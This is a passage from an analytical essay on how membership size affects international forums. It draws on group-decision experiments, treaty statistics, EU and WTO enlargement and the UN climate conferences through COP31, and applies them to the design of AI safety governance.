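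Professionals also tend to discuss the information they share, so the bias is probably not limited to students. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases, with some facts known to all three and the rest divided among them. The physicians were more likely to discuss the shared facts, and raised them earlier. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, let senior business executives find their own information about job candidates instead of assigning it. The executives also mentioned more of what they all knew, although the reasons seemed to differ from those in the laboratory.

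### Procedures that help

The Hong Kong textbook reports that the bias persisted in the 1989 experiment even when researchers told participants to hold back their initial preferences and go through all the facts. However, the review by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with structured discussions shared more information, with a correlation of 0.41 across 13 studies. Structure probably leads groups to discuss more facts overall without making them treat common and unique facts equally. *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) reports experiments consistent with this, in which groups that used an "advocacy" procedure discussed more of both kinds of facts than groups that talked freely.

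Having one member decide and the others advise may work better. Research by Lyn Van Swol, which the National Communication Association summarises, found that groups set up this way paid more attention to unshared information. The decision makers also thought more highly of advisers who told them something new, whereas in ordinary groups the members who repeated common knowledge had more influence.

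Status affects what members bring up for a similar reason. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, members may think better of one another's abilities when they hear things they already know. Members the group already considers capable, such as leaders and recognised experts, have less need to impress, so they bring up more unshared information. Among the physicians, too, team leaders helped keep unshared facts in the discussion by repeating them.

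A chair who writes the summary of a meeting is in roughly the position of Van Swol's decision maker, and has more reason to listen for new information than governments negotiating a joint declaration. The comparison is loose, because a summary binds nobody and a chair may leave out whatever would offend. A forum can also give its technical specialists a recognised role and their own session, and circulate their findings beforehand. Groups tend to discuss what their members already know, so circulating the findings would make them more likely to be discussed, provided that delegations read the papers.

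Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups shared more information when a task had a demonstrably correct answer. Deciding whether a test detects a dangerous capability is much closer to such a task than deciding whether AI should be "trustworthy". A forum would probably hear more from its specialists if it settled questions of measurement separately from questions of priority.

The evidence on varied membership is mixed. In nine studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined, teams of similar people shared more information, although the correlation was only 0.22. Varied teams shared less even though their members have more to tell one another. But disagreement can help groups use what they know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began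 with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups did better when their members disagreed at the start, even if none of them initially preferred the right candidate.

New members who dispute the founders' assumptions may therefore improve a forum's technical work. Because the benefit comes from different views, a forum could get much of it from a few well-chosen newcomers, and far more than it would get from sixty governments with similar concerns.

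### When everyone faces the same danger

In the token experiments, a group that gave too little simply earned less. Climate change and some AI hazards may be different, because giving too little could mean losing nearly everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues studied this danger with a game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each member of a six-person group received €40 and could pay up to €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group failed to collect €120, its members risked losing all the money they had kept.

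The fair share was €20 each. When the risk of loss was 90%, paying it was sensible, because a player who did so kept €20 if the group reached the target, while one who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 if the group missed it. Even so, only five of ten groups reached the target. When the risk was 50%, one of ten did, and when it was 10%, none did. At 10%, paying nothing was reasonable, since a player could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed. Participants evidently responded to the size of the risk.

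The players in that game knew exactly how much they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what groups of ten knew about the threshold for catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. Members could propose a collective target and pledge amounts before contributing, much as governments do. When they knew the threshold, most groups avoided catastrophe, and uncertainty about its severity made little difference. When they knew only that the threshold lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

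People have more reason to pay to prevent a disaster when they know how much money is needed. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten people €15. If they know that the group is €1 short of safety, whoever pays the last euro saves €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere in a €100 range, each extra euro within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the person who pays, so each person is tempted to let the others pay.

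On this evidence, a finding that a particular AI capability, measured by a particular test, makes a disaster much more likely would do more for cooperation than a statement that advanced systems might cause great harm, because the finding concerns the threshold rather than the size of the damage. A forum that replaced such findings with general statements of concern might therefore lose precision and some of its members' willingness to act.

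However, there may be no sharp threshold. The danger from AI could increase gradually, or depend on safeguards and on who uses a system, and governments cannot remove that uncertainty by agreeing on a number. A limit chosen for convenience would help only if governments believed that crossing it was dangerous or could punish whoever crossed it.

Neither experiment compared groups of different sizes, so they don't directly support keeping a forum small. The states that could cause or prevent the disaster need to accept the same evidence, whether or not they negotiate together. This is a reason to share an assessment widely, for instance through a scientific panel, even where only a few governments negotiate the limits.

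### From students to diplomats

Laboratory games are good at isolating the effect of group size. Researchers assign people to large or small groups at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the kind of people in them. These experiments can therefore show that an effect is possible and which conditions strengthen it.

The size of an effect is much harder to carry over. Students decide alone, with their own money or marks at stake, and can change their minds between rounds, whereas diplomats follow instructions from a government and may have no authority to accept a better argument. Governments also differ enormously in power, while players in most of these games had the same resources. Governments can punish and reward one another outside the meeting, and they have to explain the result at home.

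Some of these differences would weaken the shared-information bias. Diplomats prepare for months, exchange drafts and bring advisers. Motivation also seems to matter. Cruz describes an experiment by Boster, Hale and Mongeau (1990) in which 60% of initially misled groups found the right answer after the researchers made the task more appealing. Other differences would strengthen the bias. Students in a hidden-profile experiment have no reason to conceal a fact, but a government may keep the results of a model test secret to protect its companies or intelligence services. Changing the seating plan or speaking order would not bring out information that a delegation has orders to withhold.

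Surveys can get closer than experiments to the people who negotiate, but they record opinions rather than behaviour. In *Views on alternative forums for effectively tackling climate change*, Hjerpe and Nasiritousi (2015) asked participants at two UN climate conferences which forums could deal with the problem effectively. Overall, respondents preferred state-led forums that many countries attend. But preferences differed sharply between regions, and no clear alternative to the UN climate convention emerged.

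People who attend UN conferences are more likely than most to believe in them, so their overall preference for large forums is weak evidence that such forums work. The regional split is more informative because it appeared among people who had all chosen to attend the same meetings. Anyone proposing a smaller group would have to persuade regions that disagree about which group it should be.

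## What treaty statistics and the enlargement of the European Union show

Unlike surveys, treaty records show what governments have agreed to. Researchers have compared hundreds of treaties to see whether the demanding ones attract fewer members, and have followed the world trade system and the European Union (EU) as they grew. The treaty comparisons show little conflict between wide membership and demanding commitments, while the trade system offers some evidence of one. The EU mostly coped with its growth, but it had institutions that AI forums lack.

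### Which environmental treaties attract members

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and allowed for how long it had been open. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. They read the texts and recorded whether each had certain features, such as numerical targets or provisions for monitoring, rather than giving each treaty a single score for depth. The table compares treaties that have a feature with otherwise similar treaties that lack it.

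| Feature | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (could be chance) |
| Enforcement | +6% (could be chance) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |

Numerical targets deterred countries from ratifying, as the bargaining models would predict, but monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. Assistance more than offset the effect of the targets. The effects multiply in this model, so a treaty with both numerical targets and assistance for all its members would attract about 25% more ratifications than one with neither. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund for poorer countries. The model predicts 145 ratifications for it, the highest of the paper's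 predictions for nine well-known treaties.

The 648% figure probably overstates the effect of financial assistance. Governments tend to offer assistance when a problem requires both rich and poor countries to act, and they would have worked to get many members into those treaties anyway. Still, the effect was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the assistance itself mattered. The result for secretariats is also hard to interpret. Bernauer and colleagues suspect that treaties with their own secretariat require more of their members, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they excluded protocols. This is weak evidence that a permanent secretariat would drive governments away from an AI forum.

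The data also record each feature only as present or absent, so a duty to send in an annual report counts as monitoring, just as a right to inspect factories without notice would. Bernauer and colleagues tried finer scales, but many of the categories contained too few treaties. They concede that most monitoring and enforcement provisions in their data may be little more than nominal. Governments that tolerate those provisions might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into an AI laboratory.

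The coding also does not distinguish between members with different duties. It counts the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with numerical targets, although countries outside a listed group could ratify it without accepting a target. The protocol's large membership therefore fits Gilligan's argument about different duties, but does not show that most members accepted deep commitments.

### The treaties that are missing

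Negotiators consider which countries are likely to join when they decide how much a treaty should demand, so comparisons of existing treaties can understate how much depth reduces membership. Suppose that a vague treaty on any of ten problems would attract 100 countries. Adding a numerical target would reduce membership to 10 countries for the hardest problem, 20 for the next, and so on up to 100 for the easiest. On average, a target would reduce membership by 45%. But if negotiators include a target only when at least 60 countries would accept it, the treaties with targets will have 80 members on average. A researcher who compared them with the vague treaties would find a reduction of only 20%.

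Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries. They argue that bargaining cannot explain everything, because the number of ratifications would hardly vary if negotiators had fitted every treaty to its likely members. The variation does show that negotiators often misjudge or ignore what countries will accept, but the estimate will still be too low if negotiators get it right some of the time.

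The data contain only treaties that governments finished, so they omit failed negotiations and any problems that governments never negotiated over. Bernauer and colleagues accept that depth and participation may conflict while governments set the agenda and bargain, which is when new members would dilute an AI forum's work. They studied whether a demanding text keeps countries out, whereas critics of the AI summits fear that countries already taking part make the text less demanding.

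The paper illustrates the second problem by quoting Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who wrote that negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions on dumping waste at sea, and that pollution then increased. A statistical comparison would count such an agreement as shallow, but would not record the stricter text that governments might have adopted without the reluctant states.

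### Ways out of a demanding agreement

Governments may accept a demanding agreement more readily if they can suspend some of its obligations. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, examined 587 preferential trade agreements, in which countries give one another better terms than outsiders get. The deeper agreements were also more flexible. A flexible trade agreement typically has a clause that lets a member temporarily suspend a tariff cut, for instance when a surge of imports threatens an industry. The link was weaker among democracies, and in deep agreements governments attached conditions to these clauses.

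The founding texts of international organisations show a similar pattern. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, 41% of organisations that require unanimity have a clause on leaving. The share is 57% where a majority decides and each state has one vote, and 77% where some states' votes count for more. Apparently, states want a way to leave in exchange for giving up their veto.

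These are correlations, so they cannot show that anyone would have refused to sign without the clauses, but they suggest that a forum that replaces consensus with voting should expect requests for exemptions. If an AI agreement let a government suspend safety tests for any system it considered vital to its security, the government might do so for the systems that most need testing. Conditions like those in the trade agreements, perhaps a time limit and a duty to inform the other members, would reduce the damage.

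### What happened as the trade system grew

Comparing many treaties does not show what happens to a single agreement when its membership grows. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, examined this for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. They measured depth by how much more two members traded with each other than they would have otherwise. Their main data set has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012. Their model controls for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for each country's circumstances in each year.

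In 1948, when the GATT had ten members by one study's count, it raised trade between members by about 20%. By about 1964, when it had some 60 members, its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was larger at first, but it was also indistinguishable from zero by 2005, when the organisation had about 148 members. Smaller preferential agreements raised trade by about 50% on average, compared with about 8% for the GATT and WTO combined. In a later version of the study, Bearce and Eldredge also conclude that both organisations promoted trade less effectively as they grew.

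Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus. Any member could block new rules, so governments that had cut their tariffs could protect their industries by other means that the rules did not forbid. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. One round of negotiations did deepen the system despite its size and led to the WTO, but Bearce and colleagues attribute this to heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community. The next round failed after 14 years.

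This is the most direct statistical evidence that a growing membership weakens an agreement, but it has a serious flaw in that membership rose over almost the whole period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over time. The benefit of belonging could have faded because tariffs were already low, or because outsiders had opened their markets too. Controlling for each country's circumstances does not rule this out, because members' advantage over outsiders could still have shrunk for reasons unrelated to the number of members. Both organisations also worked by consensus throughout, so the data cannot show whether voting would have prevented the decline.

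The results also vary with the statistical method. Under one alternative method, GATT membership has no benefit at any size, though the WTO's effect still declines. Under another, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared. Comparisons of different organisations at one point in time have given the trade-off little support. According to Bearce and colleagues, these include *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations* (Slapin and Gray, 2014) and the study of environmental treaties.

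### The EU grows from 15 to 25 members

Ten countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, increasing its membership by two thirds in a day while it continued to make laws. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in widening membership, but the effect of enlargement is hard to isolate because the European Parliament's term ended at almost the same time and the EU had changed its institutions in preparation.

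Many politicians and academics had expected the eastern enlargement to cause gridlock. Toshkov (2015), in *The Effects of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity*, counted the laws adopted in four five-year periods, two before the enlargement and two after. The table shows the laws that the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member governments, adopted either alone or with the Parliament.

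| Period (July to June) | Regulations | Directives | Decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | 1,275 | 247 | 856 | 2,378 |
| 1999–2004 | 827 | 276 | 1,131 | 2,234 |
| 2004–2009 | 854 | 220 | 1,340 | 2,414 |
| 2009–2014 | 876 | 206 | 1,815 | 2,897 |

The total rose by 8% after the enlargement. Directives, which Toshkov thinks include many of the most important laws, fell by 20%. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted slightly more directives of its own in the same period, which partly offset the fall.

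Toshkov cites a study by Hagemann and De Clerck-Sachsse that found a steeper decline, of 30%, between the 30 months before the enlargement and the 30 months after. The short period may explain much of the difference. The Parliament passes more laws at the end of its term than at the beginning of the next. Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen also found that governments hurry laws through just before new members arrive. Both patterns would produce a temporary peak followed by a dip, even if the EU's capacity to make laws had not changed.

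The evidence on speed conflicts more directly. In *Too big to run?* (2011), Hertz and Leuffen analysed 1976 to 2006 and concluded, in a passage that Toshkov quotes, that "an increase in group size indeed slows down EU law-making". They argued that deals take more effort to arrange among more governments. Toshkov compared laws proposed before and after the May 2004 enlargement under the procedure that the Council and Parliament share, and found no discernible difference in how long they took. Directives even passed faster, with more than 60% of those proposed after the enlargement passing within two years, compared with a little under 50% of those proposed before it.

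Hertz and Leuffen's comparison goes back to when the community had nine members and adjusts for the type of law, the procedure and the voting threshold. Toshkov objects that laws and institutions had changed too much since the 1970s for such adjustments to work. Toshkov's own comparison makes none, so it includes both the EU's responses to its new size and changes unrelated to enlargement. In particular, the Council and Parliament had begun to settle more laws early through informal talks, which shortened the process. Extra members may therefore slow lawmaking under fixed rules, as Hertz and Leuffen found, even if an organisation that changes its rules can avoid the delay.

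Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, modelled how long it took to adopt 1,124 directives between 1990 and 2019. The 2004 enlargement had no significant effect. Only the 1995 enlargement, when Austria, Finland and Sweden joined, slowed lawmaking. If the number or variety of newcomers were decisive, the ten mostly post-communist countries that joined in 2004 should have caused more delay than the three rich ones that joined in 1995. A 2007 agreement that consolidated the informal talks between the Council and Parliament made lawmaking faster, which supports the view that the EU adapted. König (2007), who analysed proposals made between 1984 and 1999, found that lawmaking had also been slowing down well before 2004.

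But speed and volume are poor measures of dilution. A count of laws gives a landmark directive the same weight as a trivial one, and ministers can agree quickly on a text because it requires little. Toshkov admits that the figures measure neither the importance of the laws nor the share of Europe's problems they addressed. The figures are good evidence against gridlock but much weaker evidence that the laws stayed as strict. Toshkov also found that the new member states may have created a new line of conflict in a few fields, including environmental policy, where much of the law deals with physical hazards.

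### What the EU had and AI forums lack

The EU can pass most laws by a qualified majority, a threshold well above half, so one reluctant newcomer usually cannot stop them. Sommerer and colleagues (2021) found that international organisations in which states give up their vetoes and decide jointly perform better at making decisions. Within the EU, the evidence is less consistent. *Time is of the essence*, a study of how long EU laws take to pass, cites several earlier papers that found majority voting made lawmaking faster. But Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that after 2004, whether a directive needed unanimity or a qualified majority made no difference to how quickly it passed.

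If so, permanent staff and established routines may have helped the EU at least as much as its voting rules. The Commission drafts proposals and keeps them moving between meetings of ministers. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue that states delegate such work because cooperation takes more effort in organisations with more members and subjects. The AI summits have added both members and subjects with only an ad hoc secretariat.

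The EU also required candidates to adopt its existing laws before they joined. New members could resist later laws, but they could not demand changes to existing ones as a condition of joining. AI summits have no comparable body of rules, and each host negotiates a new declaration with whichever governments attend. A forum could copy part of the EU's approach by first agreeing on a method for testing models, then asking later members to accept it when they join.

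How much newcomers change a forum may also depend on the range of subjects it covers. *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among an organisation's members was related to its design only in general-purpose organisations. In organisations with a specific task, the two kinds of government have less reason to want different designs. A body that only tests AI models might therefore be able to admit more varied members than a summit that also deals with investment, jobs and human rights.

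## How a growing membership changed the agenda of the climate conferences

The UN climate talks have included almost every country for most of their history, and unlike EU members, the participants cannot outvote a reluctant country. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, and the treaty now has 198 parties, according to the United Nations' *UN Climate Change Conferences*. The parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). Their main technical task is mitigation, or reducing greenhouse gas emissions. They also negotiate over adaptation to a warmer climate, finance for poorer countries, and loss and damage, meaning harm that countries cannot adapt to.

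### Attendance grew much more than membership

The first conference, in Berlin in 1995, drew 117 parties and 53 states that had not yet ratified the treaty (McSweeney, 2021, *How delegations at COP climate summits have changed over time*). Thirty years later, 190 parties attended the conference in Belém, Brazil (UNFCCC, 2025, *List of participants*), only about an eighth more than the 170 states in Berlin.

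The number of people rose much faster. Governments named about 1,000 delegates for Berlin. The table gives later figures from the UNFCCC secretariat, using its *Participation breakdown* for the first three conferences shown and the Belém list for the last.

| Conference | Government delegates | Observer organisations | Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 1997 | 2,273 | 3,865 | 3,712 |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | 10,591 | 13,482 | 3,221 |
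| Lima, 2014 | 6,296 | 3,985 | 904 |
| Belém, 2025 | 16,506 | 11,306 | 2,452 |

Attendance peaks when people expect a new treaty, as they did in Copenhagen. The official total of 42,618 for Belém includes 10,786 technical, security and other staff. Government delegates, observers and media numbered 30,264, almost the same as the 30,372 McSweeney gives for Paris in 2015.

Only registration figures are available so far for the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, and the final count of people who collected a badge may be much lower. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counted 92,934 people on the provisional list, which would make it the largest conference yet. Turkey's environment ministry later reported 102,610 registrations in the first seven days, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *COP31 Zirvesi'nde Mavi Bölge'ye kayıt olanların sayısı 102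 bini aştı* (2026). The provisional list included more than 14,000 guests of the host country, compared with about 1,000 on the equivalent list for Belém. Over 34,000 people on the Antalya list were registered on government badges.

Some people with government badges are not negotiators, because some countries, including Brazil, give part of their badge allocation to campaign groups. The UNFCCC's *Statistics on Participation and in-session engagement* explains that the secretariat sets quotas for observer organisations, and the secretariat began capping campaigners and media after Copenhagen. These limits give countries a reason to share their badges. This may partly explain why observers outnumbered government delegates in Copenhagen but not in Belém.

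Extra delegates don't give a country more vetoes, but they do help it follow more of the talks. Turkey registered 2,950 people for Antalya and Brazil 1,994, while Eritrea registered three and Trinidad and Tobago four. Three delegates cannot attend a dozen negotiations held at the same time. McSweeney cites a finding by the European Capacity Building Initiative, which trains negotiators from poorer countries, that sessions with more agenda items had significantly more government participants. Longer agendas may require more negotiators, or larger delegations may add more subjects, but in either case a country with four delegates can follow a smaller share of the talks.

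### What the agendas contained

Allan and Bhandary (2024), in *What's on the Agenda?*, collected 218 agendas from all the treaty's negotiating bodies between 1995 and 2019. They sorted every item by subject and counted every appearance, 4,783 in all. Almost half were procedural, such as electing officers, and the shares below exclude them.

| Subject | Appearances | Share | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
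| Transparency (national reporting) | 538 | 22% | 1995 |
| Mitigation | 534 | 22% | 1995 |
| Finance | 266 | 11% | 1995 |
| Response measures | 224 | 9% | 1997 |
| Technology | 161 | 7% | 1995 |
| Adaptation | 116 | 5% | 1999 |
| Loss and damage | 28 | 1% | 2011 |
| Social issues | 21 | 1% | 2013 |

Mitigation and the reporting of emissions thus kept a large part of the agenda, even though the range of subjects grew, especially after 2007. The newer subjects that people often blame for crowding out emissions cuts took up little of the agenda. Some finance items also concern adaptation, so the table somewhat understates adaptation's share, but not by enough to change the ranking of subjects.

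Mitigation appeared less often towards the end of the period, falling from 40 times in 2012 to 31 in 2014 and 18 in 2019. Over the same years transparency rose from 40 appearances to 45, and finance rose slightly, as did loss and damage. Allan and Bhandary suggest that the 2015 Paris Agreement explains part of the fall in mitigation, because it lets each government choose its own emissions target and so leaves less to negotiate. New members cannot explain the fall, since nearly every state had joined years before.

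These counts measure how often a subject came up, not what negotiators did with it. Emissions from international aviation and shipping were the most frequent mitigation item, with 38 appearances, yet Allan and Bhandary found no substantive discussion of them since 2005. About half of the recurring mitigation items dealt with carbon markets or forests. In Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), which summarizes their work, they add that the agendas rarely covered emissions from the fossil fuel industry. From the beginning, the conferences had therefore kept mitigation on the agenda while largely avoiding the main source of the problem.

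Records of the negotiations show that the topics discussed changed more than the agendas did. *Cartographier la trajectoire de l'adaptation dans l'espace des négociations sur le climat* (Baya-Laffite and Cointet, 2014) draws on work with Tommaso Venturini and others on the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which summarises each day of talks in a standard format. It uses software to group related terms into 12 themes and traces each theme from 1995 to 2013. Emissions dominated the 1990s. Paying for adaptation became prominent after talks over the Kyoto Protocol broke down in The Hague in 2000, and practical adaptation measures followed from 2004. Mitigation became the leading theme again in 2009, when governments tried to agree on new emissions targets in Copenhagen. The balance of themes evidently depended on which treaty was under negotiation as well as on who took part.

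*The multifaceted nature of global climate change negotiations* (Bagozzi, 2015) analyzed ministers' and leaders' speeches at the four conferences from 2010 to 2013 using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Developing countries' concerns dominated the speeches, and the analysis suggested that a smaller core group might reduce that dominance. This is the best statistical support in the climate literature for the view that a smaller group would discuss different things. The evidence is limited because membership hardly changed over those four years and ministers often speak for an audience at home.

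Getting a subject discussed is also easier than getting money for it. *Post Paris agreement negotiations* (2024) compared developing countries' requests between 2017 and 2023 with what the conferences decided. It found progress on 29 issues, nothing on 16, and an acknowledgement without a full response on 18, which were mainly about finance.

### Who widened the agenda, and who resisted

Every party must agree to a new agenda item, so the consensus rule can keep subjects off the agenda as well as weaken decisions on them. In 2011, India asked for an item on intellectual property but did not get one. In 2005, however, two developing countries, Costa Rica and Papua New Guinea, made the mitigation agenda more complete by proposing an item on deforestation, a large source of emissions.

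Loss and damage took much longer. In 1991, the Pacific island state of Vanuatu proposed a way to compensate for climate damage, but the conference agreed to create a fund only in 2022. *Dynamic networks of negotiation for international climate change cooperation* (Almquist, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the delay to developed countries, which narrowed the issue and made the talks less open. Even in 2022, an early version of the agenda left the subject out. High-income countries then signalled that they would not obstruct it, according to Boston University's *Seizing the COPportunity*.

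Some of the widening of the agenda came from countries that opposed strong mitigation. "Response measures", the side effects of climate policy, particularly on developing countries that depend on selling fossil fuels, appeared on agendas almost twice as often as adaptation and eight times as often as loss and damage. Baya-Laffite and Cointet describe how members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, demanded compensation for the oil they would no longer sell. They tied this demand to help for countries vulnerable to climate change, which held up work on adaptation until governments separated the two issues in Bali in 2007.

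That is dilution by almost any standard, but the oil exporters responsible for it had been in the talks from the beginning. Adaptation is harder to classify. Some participants feared that it would distract from cutting emissions or even replace it. Others replied that warming would harm poor countries whatever happened to emissions. Adaptation arguably belongs in a technical risk agenda because sea walls and drought-resistant crops reduce specific dangers, though they do nothing about the cause of warming.

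### How small islands won a 1.5°C limit

The strongest case for a wide membership comes from the small island states. By 2009, the large economies had settled on 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures as the limit for global warming, and that July the Major Economies Forum, a group of 17 large emitters, recognised it in a declaration. For low-lying states such as the Maldives and Tuvalu, 2°C could mean losing much of their land. The Alliance of Small Island States, which negotiates for about 40 such states, asked for a limit of 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries came to support it.

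The islands did not secure a 1.5°C goal in Copenhagen in 2009, but the accord negotiated there called for a later review of the goal. A year later in Cancún, governments formally adopted 2°C and agreed to review between 2013 and 2015 whether it was strict enough and to consider 1.5°C instead. The islands had thereby gotten scientists to examine a demand that others could otherwise dismiss as political.

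To answer it, governments set up a structured expert dialogue, in which negotiators questioned more than 70 experts over four sessions. Its 2015 report concluded that 2°C of warming was not safe and that governments should treat it as an upper limit to defend. The report described the science on 1.5°C as less robust but projected that lower warming would avoid some serious risks. Saudi Arabia resisted drawing conclusions from the review, and the Paris conference did little more than take note of the dialogue's work.

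The Paris Agreement nevertheless commits its parties to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Paris conference also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, to report on what 1.5°C of warming would involve.

The resulting special report, published in October 2018, made the difference between the two limits much more precise:

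| | 1.5°C of warming | 2°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one per century | at least one per decade |
| Fall in CO₂ emissions by 2030, from 2010 | about 45% | about 25% |
| Net-zero CO₂ emissions | around 2050 | around 2070 |

A forum of the largest emitters would probably not have asked for this research, because its members had already settled on a weaker limit and had less to lose from it. The islands emitted little, so they would have had a poor claim to a seat in such a forum. Yet they knew about a hazard that the large emitters had underrated, and their persistence led to a stricter limit, a formal review and a better scientific account of the risk. Wide membership strengthened the technical agenda, as measured by attention and precision.

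The Paris Agreement does not divide the necessary cuts among countries, so a large emitter could accept the 1.5°C goal without accepting any particular reduction. Governments also declared in Paris that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, which removed one possible cost to rich countries. By the World Meteorological Organization's estimate, 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The goal refers to a long-term average, so one year does not break it, but emissions remain far above the path that the special report described. The limit did give campaigners, courts and governments a benchmark for national targets, and some governments adopted net-zero laws with the report in mind. It is hard to know how much emissions would have differed under a 2°C goal alone.

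### The dispute over one verb in Katowice

Governments had asked for the special report, but two months after its publication they could not agree on how to respond to it. At the December 2018 conference in Katowice, Poland, the treaty's scientific advisory body considered a draft that would "note" the report. The Maldives, speaking for the small islands, proposed changing this to "welcome", and many countries agreed, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused.

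The US government said it would thank the scientists, but that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. Attempts at a compromise failed. Under the treaty's draft rules, unfinished items move to the next session, so the advisory body ended its meeting with no text on the report. At the end of the conference, all the parties did agree to welcome the report's "timely completion" and to invite countries to use its information, without taking a position on its findings.

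When the advisory body returned to the subject in June 2019, Saudi Arabia wanted the text to stress gaps and uncertainties in the science. Negotiators closed the item by thanking the IPCC without endorsing its findings.

The four governments that objected could not change the special report, which anyone could read, but they delayed the conference's use of its findings by about three years. In Glasgow in 2021, the conference recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut in CO₂ emissions by 2030 and net zero around the middle of the century, which are the report's main numbers. The delay was a real loss given the 2030 deadline, but letting the four governments edit the findings would have done more harm.

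### Fossil fuels from Glasgow to Antalya

Burning coal, oil and gas causes most of the warming, yet no conference decision called for using less of any of them until Glasgow in 2021. There, India and China insisted at the last minute on changing the "phase-out" of coal power to a "phase-down". In Dubai in 2023, governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The United Arab Emirates, a major oil producer, presided over that conference, and more than 80,000 people attended, a record at the time.

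The next conferences did not build on it. In Belém, more than 80 countries supported a "roadmap" for the transition, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels directly. In Antalya there was no main decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the parties failed to agree on a "pact" that would have summed up the conference.

Accounts of that failure differ over who caused it. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of parties blocked language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text that omitted it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often supports developing countries' positions, blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition, and report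 that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes rifts over finance and equity as well as fossil fuels.

The accounts are compatible on the main point, that both sides used the veto. Oil exporters had long used it to weaken texts, and this time countries that wanted a stronger text used it to reject a weak one. Whether that protected the technical agenda depends on what happens next. An empty declaration might have given governments an excuse to do nothing, but according to the European Parliament's researchers, its collapse also meant losing provisions on mitigation, adaptation and early warning systems.

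Chatterjee and Kung report that the separate negotiations in Antalya produced decisions on adaptation plans, the Adaptation Fund, finance and technology, though they consider the results weak. The parties could not agree on the work programme for mitigation or on guidance for national emissions targets, the two items that dealt most directly with cutting emissions. They also failed to agree on response measures, the oil exporters' own subject.

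### Size or the consensus rule?

Results did not steadily worsen as membership grew, which suggests that the number of members was not the main cause of weak outcomes. The conference agreed on binding targets for rich countries in Kyoto with 155 parties present, failed to adopt a treaty in Copenhagen with more than 180, and adopted one in Paris with a similar number. Attendance does not explain the results either, since the huge Dubai conference produced the clearest statement on fossil fuels, while the much smaller one in Belém produced a text that did not mention them.

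The countries that blocked the Katowice text were also early members. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States had all ratified the treaty before the first conference. All but Kuwait belong to the G20, the group of large economies, so limiting the conference to G20 members would have kept most of the objectors and removed most of the islands that wanted to welcome the report.

Under a majority rule, four states could not have stopped the text. The parties have never agreed on such a rule. They have applied draft rules of procedure since the beginning, except for the one on voting, as Allan and Bhandary explain. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in the 1990s, and without an agreed rule the conference decides by consensus.

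Almquist and colleagues object to explanations of this kind because features of the talks that have hardly changed, such as equal standing for every country and the main negotiating blocs, cannot easily explain why some conferences succeed and others fail. The same applies to the consensus rule, which was in force in both Paris and Antalya. However, a constant rule can have different effects as governments change. The United States joined a coalition for high ambition in Paris under one president and sided with Saudi Arabia in Katowice under the next.

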